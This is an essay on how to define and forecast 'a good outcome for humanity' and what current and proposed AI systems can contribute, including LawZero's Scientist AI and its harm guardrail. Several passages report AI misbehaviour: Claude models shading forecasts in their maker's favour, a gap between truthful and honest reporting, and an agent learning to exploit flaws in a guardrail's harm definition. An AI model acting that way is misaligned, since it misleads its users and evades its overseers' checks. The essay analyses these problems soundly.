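### Rewriting "humanity has a good outcome by 2100"

Taken literally, this phrase doesn't make sense, because an outcome is a whole future, which cannot be complete by 2100. Three steps turn the phrase into a question that passes the clarity test, but each leaves something out.

| Step | Question after this step | What the step leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the time and the people | Are most people alive at the end of 2100 living good lives? | Everything after 2100, everyone who died earlier, animals and digital minds |
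| Replace "good lives" with facts | Does the world have a large population, long lives and governments that people can vote out? | Friendship, pleasure, meaning, and how the worst off live |
| Fix the numbers, sources and deadline | The full question below | Whatever official figures miss, and any good world in which nobody publishes them |

The full question could be "Will all three of these statements be true of 2100, according to the first figures for that year that each publisher releases before 1 January 2104 (UTC)?"

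- The United Nations estimates the world's population at 4 billion or more.
- The United Nations estimates life expectancy at birth, for the whole world, at 75.0 years or more.
- At least half of the people in the United Nations estimate live in countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index does not class as authoritarian.

If any of these figures is missing at the deadline, the answer is no.

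A clairvoyant could answer this question by reading a few tables. But a world could meet the criteria in 2100 and collapse in 2101, and a thriving world would fail them if it had replaced the United Nations with something better. If people live as software by then, a statistician would decide whether they count.

The choice of conditions can also decide whether the minister's policy looks good. Suppose each of the four futures used to illustrate vagueness would be in place by 2100, and people live long lives in all of them except extinction. If the question includes the condition about democracy, only the free future passes, as on the strict sharpening, and the policy makes a yes more likely. Dropping that condition lets every future except extinction pass, as on the lax sharpening, and the policy then makes a yes less likely. Both versions pass the clarity test, so whoever writes the question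 in effect chooses one sharpening of "good", regardless of the forecaster's skill.

### Measuring wellbeing

An index of wellbeing might capture more of what matters than population and life expectancy do. Economic output, the most familiar measure of progress, leaves out most of what makes a life go well, so some governments use the WELLBY. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A policy that raises a thousand people's satisfaction by half a point for four years produces 2,000 WELLBYs.

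Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, object that a single score can hide a decline in some part of life. They propose six dimensions of flourishing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Each combines what people say about themselves with other data, such as preventable deaths, debt, volunteering or air quality. The total is a weighted sum,

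F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

where the letters after each weight ω stand for the six dimensions in the order above, and the weights add up to 1. The "return on flourishing" of a policy is the change in F divided by the resources spent on it.

This is much closer to what people care about than economic output is. But someone must choose the weights, which brings back the problem of aggregation. Suppose a policy raises financial wellbeing by 3 points and lowers relational wellbeing by 2. F rises by about 0.17 if both have a weight of 1/6, but falls by 0.1 if the weights are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively.

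Ruan and colleagues partly deal with this by adding minimum requirements. Besides a positive return from an AI project, they require that no important dimension fall below an agreed threshold, that no affected group suffer an unacceptable loss, and that the result hold up under other reasonable weights. In their example, a company introduces AI that raises output by 15 percent and cuts errors by 12 percent, but its workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. The company would have to redesign the project before expanding it.

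Floors are an improvement, because people who disagree about weights may still agree on what nobody should have to put up with. The paper is less convincing when it turns the index into a goal for AI systems, R = αΠ + βF, where Π is something like profit, F is the index, and α and β are weights. A large enough profit can make up for any fall in flourishing, which is what the floors are meant to prevent. Ruan and colleagues say their index is not a ready-made goal for AI and still needs testing and democratic approval.

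For the minister's question, the larger limitation of an index is that it only describes how people are doing now. Falling scores could be an early warning, but a society with high scores could still be about to lose control of its future.

### Asking future judges

Another option is to leave the verdict to people who will know how things turned out. The question might be whether most of 1,000 randomly chosen adults in 2100, judging from a history that both sides of the debate have approved, will say that the world is better than it was in 2026. Nobody has to list in advance everything that could make life good, so the judges can consider things that no one today has thought of.

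A forecast of how a panel will judge an outcome is easy to misreport as the probability of that outcome. For the panel described in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected. An expected share of 23 percent could mean that 23 percent of panelists are certain to say "rapid", or that there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will and otherwise no one will. The chance that a majority says "rapid" is zero in the first case and 23 percent in the second.

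The future also shapes the people who judge it. A permanent elite that controls schools and news could raise people who sincerely approve of it, and those who died along the way get no vote. Extinction would leave no judges, so the question needs a rule that counts extinction as a no. Judges work best if people are still free to think and speak, and whether they will be is part of what the minister wants to know.

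### When the measure becomes the target

Any such measure may stop being a good one once a government makes it a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A government that wants more countries to be counted as democracies could press for elections that change nothing. A hospital that has to reduce sickness among its staff could discourage them from reporting it. Some indicators are ambiguous even when no one is manipulating them. As Ruan and colleagues note, growing use of support services could mean that people are worse off or that help has become easier to get.

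This can happen even if nobody lies to the forecaster. Suppose policy A improves people's lives and gives the full question above a 60 percent chance of a yes, while policy B changes how countries record deaths and gives it a 90 percent chance. An honest, perfectly calibrated system would report those figures, and a minister who picks the policy with the highest number would choose B. The more policies the minister has the system compare, the more likely one of them is to raise the measure without improving anything.

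One reply is that no single question has to stand in for a good outcome, because several narrow ones can bound its probability. If N is something that every good future requires, and S is something that guarantees a good future, then

P(S) ≤ P(good) ≤ P(N)

On Christiano's figures, the upper limit on the probability of a good outcome is 78 percent if no future with an AI takeover counts as good. Also ruling out futures in which most people die soon lowers the limit to 69 percent, and ruling out all irreversible damage lowers it to 54 percent. The 69 percent limit depends on how much takeover and mass death overlap. Someone who knew only that takeover had a 22 percent chance and mass death a 20 percent chance could put the chance of at least one of them anywhere between 22 and 42 percent.

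People can reject a step if they disagree with its premise. Christiano himself thinks a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future. Still, the upper limit is easier to agree on, because people with very different values mostly recognise the same disasters. The lower limit requires a condition that guarantees a good future, and people disagree much more about what that condition is. Long lives and fair elections, for example, are not enough if the same world contains billions of suffering animals or digital minds.

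Such limits can still settle some decisions. If a good outcome has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 without a policy and between 0.5 and 0.7 with it, the policy is better under any definition of a good outcome within those limits. If the ranges overlap, the narrow questions at least show which disagreement about values the choice depends on. Using several questions also makes gaming harder, especially if the government doesn't set targets for some of them and uses those only to check whether the others are still informative.

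Forecasting narrow questions first can also improve a broad forecast. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had an AI system forecast three to five related subquestions before answering each one. The average squared error of the final forecasts fell from 0.141 to 0.132, a modest gain on questions that were already precise and resolved within about three months.

But the list of narrow questions has to be balanced. In the notes to his market, Yudkowsky warns that people give a possibility more probability when it is split into many parts. If a minister's staff list fifteen ways for the future to go wrong and one way for it to go well, the estimate they get will probably be too gloomy, and the opposite list will probably make it too hopeful. They can check for this by also asking for the probability that at least one of the fifteen happens and comparing it with the answers for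 the separate parts.

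## What present AI systems can do with the question

Accurate forecasts on narrow questions can put limits on the probability of a good outcome. AI systems now make such forecasts about as well as the best people, but their record comes from questions that are resolved within months, and the minister is asking about the whole future of humanity.

### The forecasting record

People and AI programs forecast a wide variety of events in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest held by Metaculus. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems already held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could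 not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

A single win could partly be luck, so a separate Metaculus series gives a better comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and submit a forecast. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or what the average US petrol price will be in April. Some ask for the probability of a yes, some for probabilities over a range of numbers, and some for a choice among several options. All have written resolution criteria. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them.

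The bots' score on each question is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, p is the probability that the professionals gave it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots say 60 percent, the professionals say 50 and the event happens, the bots score about +18. If it doesn't happen, the bots gave the actual result 40 percent against the professionals' 50, so they score about −22. The last column below converts the average scores into a typical difference in probability.

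| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93 percent of the time, so the professionals' lead is not evidence that they were the better team. They did do better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies only to the best-built systems.

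The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark. But on some ForecastBench questions the forecasters see a market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it. A bot could therefore come close to the superforecasters on those questions by copying the market. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, raises another objection, though the company offers clients human superforecasts and so has an interest in the matter. The company's only evidence that AI still lags behind is a small sample of client work, but it is right that tournament questions are short-term and that this limits the conclusions.

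### From tournament questions to the fate of humanity

Forecasting elections as well as the best people does not show that a system can judge humanity's prospects as well as anyone. The minister's question is vague and concerns a single, distant future, unlike the many exact, near-term questions used in forecasting tournaments.

In a forecasting tournament, the question writers define the terms in advance. If a question is still unclear, the organisers can cancel it without hurting anyone's score, as Metaculus did with 30 of 327 questions in the spring season. A bot's score is therefore not evidence that it can choose a sensible meaning for a vague word.

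Small errors can add up in a long-range forecast. Suppose a free society has a 95 percent chance of getting through each of the next ten decades. Its chance of lasting the century is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A system that estimates 90 percent for each decade would put that chance at 35 percent. Yet if it also gave 90 percent on separate questions about events with a 95 percent chance, it would trail a perfect forecaster by only about 1.7 points per question. That is not much more than the spring gap, which was too small to distinguish from chance. A steady bias that a tournament could easily miss can thus move a century-long forecast by 25 percentage points. Errors in random directions would have less effect because they would partly cancel.

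Testing long forecasts directly would take decades, by which time the system that made them would be obsolete. Researchers could instead ask a model to pretend it is 1950 and forecast the year 2000, but its training data describes what happened in between. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites research that found limits to how well models can simulate not knowing about later events.

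Even an AI system that perfectly matched the best human forecasters might not be much use here. Tournament scores mostly rank forecasters against each other, as the blogger Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so they are informative only if some of those forecasters are known to be good at the task. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are accurate about the next century. In the 2022 tournament, they thought extinction from AI was much less likely than the AI experts did, so an AI system could not match both groups.

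Parts of the skill plausibly carry over, such as splitting a question into smaller ones, which improved the forecasts in Bosse and colleagues' experiment. In the earlier example, the treaty has a 0.6 chance of holding, and the probability of a good outcome is 0.8 if it holds and 0.3 if it fails, or 0.60 overall. Whether the treaty will hold is an ordinary forecasting question, and an AI system may well answer it as well as anyone. But estimating the 0.8 and the 0.3 means answering the minister's original question again, with the treaty's fate assumed. If the right figures were 0.5 and 0.2, the overall probability would be 0.38, and a perfect forecast about the treaty would not reveal the mistake.

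Base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, are another standard tool. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues had four models answer 100 questions with 38 different prompts. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The models scored between 0.208 and 0.227. Two prompts that told them to start from the frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011 and 0.014, too little to rule out chance. These were models from 2024, and today's bots use far more elaborate methods. But a base rate requires a set of similar cases, and there is no agreed set for the future of a civilisation.

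The minister has a further reason for caution if much of the future depends on AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, and some experts doubt that forecasting AI poses a special problem. But repeated errors in the same direction are the kind of bias that grows over a long forecast.

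### What difference a policy makes

The minister also wants to compare a future with the policy to one without it. This requires conditional questions, which tournaments seldom include. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expect it to improve gradually.

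Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister, because it comes from conditioning on the policy, when the decision calls for imaging. Suppose a crisis and a calm period are equally likely, with these invented probabilities:

| Situation | Government adopts the policy | Good outcome with the policy | Good outcome without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Calm | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

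The policy raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.3 to 0.4 in a crisis and from 0.7 to 0.8 otherwise. But 80% of governments that adopt it are in a crisis, compared with 20% of those that don't. The probability of a good outcome is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 among governments that adopt the policy and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62 among those that don't. A forecaster who reported those two figures would be correct, but the minister, relying on them, would reject a helpful policy.

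The remedy is to forecast separately for crisis and calm, so that each comparison is made under similar conditions. Alexander suggests that AI could do this on a scale no human team could manage. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a machine would only need more computing to cover them. At least one company tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method can also correct only for background facts that someone thought to include.

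The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure this skill. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to see how often each result follows. They can then check causal forecasts against these frequencies, which is impossible with real history. But the game has its own scoring system, so the researchers do not have to decide what a good outcome for a civilisation is.

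### Whether the numbers fit together

Researchers can test one part of forecasting skill, consistency, without waiting for any outcome. For example, "the treaty holds and there is no war" cannot be more likely than "the treaty holds". People often break this rule when the added detail makes a story more plausible. Jhang cites an experiment in which GPT-5's judgments broke the rule 18.8 percent of the time and people's judgments broke it 58.5 percent of the time. The best models were nearly consistent in Potash's tests, which also suggests progress.

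Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on several kinds of judgement. In one task, 10 percent of cases have a condition, and a test detects 90 percent of those but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. Among 100 cases, the test gives 9 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so the probability of the condition after an alarm is 50 percent. Models that worked through this arithmetic step by step made almost no error.

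The form of the request still mattered. In a later experiment, Jhang asked for several estimates at once, and in some conditions also for a weight showing how likely each estimate was to be right. Asking for weights raised the average error on these problems by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between answers to matching questions with different framing by 3.88 points. Using the weights in the average, instead of counting each estimate equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from requesting the weights. A careful official might well ask for weights, hoping for a more considered answer.

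An irrelevant number in the question can also pull the estimate towards it. Jhang measures this by giving a model a high number in one conversation and a low one in another, and calculating

ln(estimate after the high number / estimate after the low one) ÷ ln(high number / low number)

A result of 0 means no pull, and 1 means that the estimate moves as much as the number does. If the numbers are 150 and 67 and the estimates are 105 and 95, the result is about 0.12. Some earlier studies that Jhang reviews found a weaker pull in larger models and reasoning models, but one found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number. A minister who mentions that a rival's adviser said 30 percent may therefore affect the model's answer.

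Instructions meant to improve reasoning can also make forecasts worse. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, most prompts made little difference, but telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of updating probabilities on evidence, worsened the Brier score by 0.030. The models' answers were on average 20 percentage points from 50 percent, instead of 13. The researchers could tell this was a mistake because all 100 questions had been resolved by the end of 2024. The minister's question can't be checked this way, so a more decisive answer would only look more confident.

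A model can pass every consistency test and still make inaccurate forecasts. For example, giving a good outcome a 90 percent chance and any other outcome 10 percent is consistent, but so is reversing the two figures.

### How models treat a vague word

A careful human adviser would probably respond to the minister by asking what "good" means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different correct answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models correctly labelled 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when the models were simply asked the questions, typically over 95 percent of responses contained an answer. Even the models that asked for clarification most often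 did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

The 60 to 80 percent is less impressive than it looks, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the latest ones may ask for clarification more often. It is still worrying for the minister that the models asked even less when the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, since a system advising a government would presumably read a great deal before answering. Compared with people, the models also rarely gave scope as the reason for an ambiguity, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. This is a worry too, because much of what is unclear about "a good outcome for humanity" is scope, such as which people count and over how many centuries.

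A model can only raise the meanings it is able to produce. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, call the full set of valid answers to a question its world ambiguity, and the part that a given model can produce its model ambiguity. The snake in *The Jungle Book* has one voice actor in the 1967 film and another in the 2016 film. For a model that only has information about one of the films, there is nothing to clarify. To estimate a model's set of answers, their method works as follows:

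1. Ask the model several times for every plausible answer to the question.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer is correct.
3. Put the rewritten question to the same model repeatedly, and keep the answer if it comes back reliably.

Larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of listing them all. These questions had known answers, such as films, and models may also leave out some views of welfare when asked to list them.

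The method would need a change before anyone used it on the minister's question. Tang and colleagues treat two rewritten questions as equivalent if they have the same answer, which makes sense for questions about voice actors. But "no extinction by 2100" and "no dictatorship by 2100" might both have a probability of 80 percent, and the method would then merge two definitions that could justify opposite policies.

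In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define ambiguity collapse as a model picking one of several legitimate interpretations of a contested term, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle it. Their definition includes vagueness as a kind of ambiguity. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book.

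People and institutions also decide what vague words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think AI systems differ because one system can do this for vast numbers of users, because its polished answers tend to end the discussion, and because there is usually no recognisable procedure or author to appeal against. They accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. That seems right when a parent asks if a film is suitable, but it is harder to defend when a government is the user, partly because vague goals hold coalitions together. Parties that disagree about freedom and equality can all vote for a law that requires "a good outcome for humanity", and an AI system that gave a single probability would be adopting one party's definition without saying so.

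### Whose idea of a good future

A model that answers without a stated definition must still decide what counts as a good outcome, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that it may replace the user's criteria with its own while presenting the result as neutral. They cite work showing that different models apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech" when deciding what to remove, and evidence that models disproportionately reflect the opinions of particular demographic and ideological groups. Incompatible definitions would give different answers to two governments that bought different systems, while a bias shared across models could give every government the same answer, based on the same people's values. Both problems could occur, with different terms, and neither finding is specifically about humanity's future.

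A model's maker can also affect its answers. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models gave lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the investment was in Anthropic. That was a factual question with a right answer. A forecast of a "good" outcome also depends on how the model defines "good", so a similar shift could affect both the definition and the forecast.

Direct evidence about long-run estimates comes from Kauk's study, where the models' median of 10 percent was close to the medians in the AI Impacts surveys of researchers. The similarity does not prove that the models copied the surveys, but it recalls Dominus's point that a forecaster who repeats the market price on ForecastBench looks as good as the market. Published surveys are the closest equivalent to a market price for humanity's long-run future. On ForecastBench, later events can show whether a forecast that differed from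 the market price was more accurate, but no result will show whether an answer of 2 percent or 40 percent in Kauk's study was better or worse than the surveys' estimates.

### A test with five definitions

Anyone with access to a model can test which definition of a good outcome its answers fit. They can ask it for the probability of a good outcome for humanity without defining "good", and then for the probability of each of five outcomes with exact or fairly exact definitions. Each request goes in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The answers in this table are invented.

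| Outcome | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| A: Humans are not extinct in 2100 | 97% |
| B: By 2100 there has been no extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human influence | 88% |
| C: People in 2100 are on average more satisfied with their lives than people were in 2026 | 66% |
| D: The same as C, and most people can vote out their government | 41% |
| E: The future achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one | 12% |
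| "A good outcome for humanity", with no definition | 64% |

One answer to each question is not enough, because repeated answers to the same prompt can have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 25 answers to each, the averages have a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Gaps of more than 6 points are then probably real. The average for the undefined question is within 2 points of the average for C and more than 20 points from those for B and D. The answers can also be checked for consistency, since B cannot be more likely than A, or D more likely than C.

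The match with C could be a coincidence, since a model whose answers fit B half the time and D the other half would average 64.5 percent. One can test this by repeating all the requests with an added assumption, for example that a kind and competent dictator will rule the world permanently from 2050. The answer for D should drop to nearly zero, while B and C may hardly change. If the answer to the request without a definition stays near 64 percent, it still fits C, but if it falls to about 44 percent, the mixture of B and D is the better explanation.

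A second version removes the forecasting. The questioner tells the model to assume that the free and prosperous future has a probability of 25 percent, the comfortable but powerless one 10, the benevolent dictatorship 60 and extinction 5, then asks for the probability of a good outcome. Every combination of these futures has a different total, so the answer can show which ones the model counted as good. An answer of 25 percent means only the free future, 35 means the comfortable one as well, and 95 means everything except extinction. An answer such as 49 matches no combination and suggests that the model gave partial credit to the middle futures or averaged over several definitions. Swapping the figures around and asking again would help to rule out coincidence.

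This version can also show whose values a model applies. A researcher can ask the same question in several languages, or say that it comes from ministers of different parties, and check whether the total changes. Because the prompt fixes every probability, a model that answers 35 percent and one that answers 95 percent differ only in whether they count life under a kind dictator as good.

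## A proposed AI that only reports probabilities

Today's language models learn first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people like. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that does neither, which his Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, calls Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, would take a statement in ordinary language and return the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the plan. If someone asked such a system about "a good outcome for humanity", the meaning of its answer would depend on how it had learned the word "good".

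### Who said what, and whether it is true

Before training, a separate step would sort all text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results would count as factual observations. Everything else would be stored as a communication act, which records that someone asserted something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record that the society said this would be true, even though the claim itself is false.

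The system has to infer whether the claim itself is true, which is a hidden variable. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.3 that a drug lowers blood pressure. A careful journal would report this with probability 0.8 if true and 0.1 if false. Once the journal reports it, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.77. The manufacturer would make the same claim with probability 0.95 if true and 0.9 if false, so an advertisement alone would raise the probability only to 0.31.

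Doing this with all the data at once gives the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data. This is close to the evidential probability that the minister wanted. For the prior, Bengio's team suggests one that favours theories with short descriptions.

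Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor, a neural network, would approximate it. It could answer directly, or a second component could first propose intermediate statements, such as "the treaty will hold", for the Predictor to evaluate. Training would reward answers only for their closeness to the posterior, regardless of their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call such a system honest because its answers would not depend on what anyone wants to hear. Its answers could still be wrong if the data or the prior were poor.

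### Moral claims in the training data

The data would include "Torture is wrong" only as a record that a particular person said it. People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree on whether somebody made one. The July 2026 paper therefore limits its accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value, and says that Scientist AI has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth".

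That avoids a philosophical dispute while collecting data, but the dispute returns when someone asks a moral question. The design turns "Red is the best color" into a statement about the speaker's preference, but gives "the drug lowers blood pressure" a hidden variable for whether it is true. Whoever builds the sorting step must decide which treatment suits "permanent rule by an elite is bad". If they treat it as a preference, the system can estimate how many people disapprove of elite rule, but has no variable for whether elite rule is bad. If they treat it as a factual claim, the system will return a probability that the statement is true.

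That probability might have little to do with ethics. The drug's effect on blood pressure helps to explain the journal's report and the patients' measurements. Philosophers disagree about whether the wrongness of torture explains anything in this way, since sympathy and upbringing may be enough to explain why people condemn it. If people would condemn torture with probability 0.95 whether or not it is wrong, their condemnation doesn't change the prior probability that it is wrong, however many people condemn it. A moral realist can reply that people condemn torture partly because it is wrong. In that case their condemnation is evidence, but its strength depends on how reliable people's moral judgement is, which nobody can check.

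If data cannot decide between moral views, their relative probabilities will depend on the prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prior for theories of how the world works, in which a theory's probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe it. A problem arises only if someone extends this prior to moral views. Suppose each extra bit halves the probability, and "add up everyone's welfare" is 20 bits shorter than a view with separate terms for freedom, equality and friendship. The prior would then favour the plain sum by about a million to one. Favouring brevity has worked well in physics, but brevity seems a poor reason to accept the repugnant conclusion.

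The plan works better if the user supplies the moral standard. LawZero expects the Predictor to be able to estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle, without being motivated to uphold it. The minister could ask how likely the policy is to lead to imprisonment without trial, and then decide how much that matters. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* makes this separation of prediction from moral judgment a design principle, modeled on scientific theories, which describe what is rather than what ought to be.

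### How words would get their meaning

The network also has to attach the right meaning to each hidden variable. Bengio's team relies on semantic anchoring, the idea that a variable's meaning comes from all the evidence it has to fit, including paraphrases, translations, implications, contradictions and measurements. For example, the variable for the statement that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F has to agree with the same figure in Celsius, with thermometer readings and with reports in Croatian. If the variable instead meant "most newspapers say it was 55.9°F", it would fit the thermometer readings badly whenever the newspapers were wrong. The network would need extra exceptions to explain the data, and training would penalise them.

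This assumes that one meaning fits the evidence clearly better than the others. That is plausible for temperature, but no instrument measures goodness, and people apply the word "good" in conflicting ways. The shortest explanation of how they use it might involve one hidden variable for goodness, several for different ideas of goodness, or only people's attitudes. Usage also leaves borderline cases open, so the strict, middle and lax sharpenings may fit it about equally well. If Horgan and Timmons's two planets can share a meaning of "permissible" while using the word very differently, usage may not determine what moral words mean at all.

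When anchoring is weak, the system should spread its probability over the possible readings or decline to answer. The paper calls the relevant requirement semantic coverage, which means the system must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data warrant it. This would improve on a chatbot that picks one reading without saying so. However, every statement in the framework is either true or false, so averaging over readings assumes that "good" has an exact but hidden boundary, as epistemicists believe. A minister who rejects that view would have to ask about each sharpening of "good" separately.

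The team proposes tests of anchoring, such as checking whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations. A system could pass these tests for the word "good" and still have learned only the idea of goodness held by the people who wrote most of its training text.

Even a network with the right meanings might not report what it believes. Researchers call the problem of getting it to do so eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that rewarding a network for saying what is true (truthfulness) does not always lead it to say what it believes (honesty). Developers can also reward true answers only where they can observe the truth, and they cannot observe whether a future is good. Scientist AI would have to put its intermediate reasoning into words, and training would check whether the probabilities in that reasoning are consistent.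 Its designers concede that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

### When the system withholds an answer

The guardrail is a check that the surrounding program runs before it releases an answer. The designers first specify a harmful event, H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system releases its answer q, and the probability if it gives no answer. The guardrail compares the two:

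Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | no answer)

Here Q is the Predictor's probability, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction".

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent and estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 0.1 percent, Δ would be about 6.1, and almost any threshold would block the answer.

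Log-odds are very sensitive to changes in probability near zero. A rise in the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.1 percent gives a Δ of 2.3, while a rise from 30 to 35 percent gives only 0.23. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds over fifty times as much probability of harm. That may suit questions about toxins, where deaths are unlikely without the AI's answer, but it poorly suits a policy question where disaster is already fairly likely.

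The rule also assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. The minister is in such a situation, because a minister who gets no answer still has to adopt or reject the policy.

Choosing H is a moral decision, which the authors leave to people without recommending a choice. The 2025 paper says that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. But the July 2026 paper argues that H need not be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and the Predictor has no goal of achieving or avoiding H. This is an advantage over giving an AI a flawed objective to maximise, but a smaller one if the guardrail supervises another AI that pursues goals, because that AI might learn to exploit flaws in H.

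### Three readings of "harm"

If the designers describe H in ordinary language, the system may find several plausible readings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier rule for such cases, using the example of a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. The rule is to use the most alarming estimate, as long as every member's theory is plausible enough to take seriously, because averaging the estimates could understate the danger if the correct member is in the minority.

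The rule applies the same way to readings of a word. The figures in this example are invented, and the weights are the posterior probabilities of the readings.

| What "harm" means | Weight | Chance that the action causes it | Weight × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many people die | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Many people die or lose their homes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Many people die, lose their homes or lose a basic freedom | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

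The average is the sum of the last column, 0.061. The simplest cautious rule is to find the reading with the largest product, here the third, and use its chance of harm, 0.4, as an upper bound.

The average is the better estimate when errors in either direction matter equally, as in an ordinary forecast. The bound is better for a veto, where missing a serious harm is much worse than blocking something harmless. If the limit is 10 percent, a veto based on the average allows the action, while one based on the bound blocks it.

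The guardrail in the July 2026 paper uses the Predictor's overall probability, which is an average over readings, and relies on a low threshold to make it cautious. Suppose the chance of harm if nobody acts is 1 percent on every reading. The action then has a Δ of about 1.9 on the average and 4.2 on the third reading alone. With a threshold of 2, the guardrail would allow the action, but it would block it if it used only the third reading.

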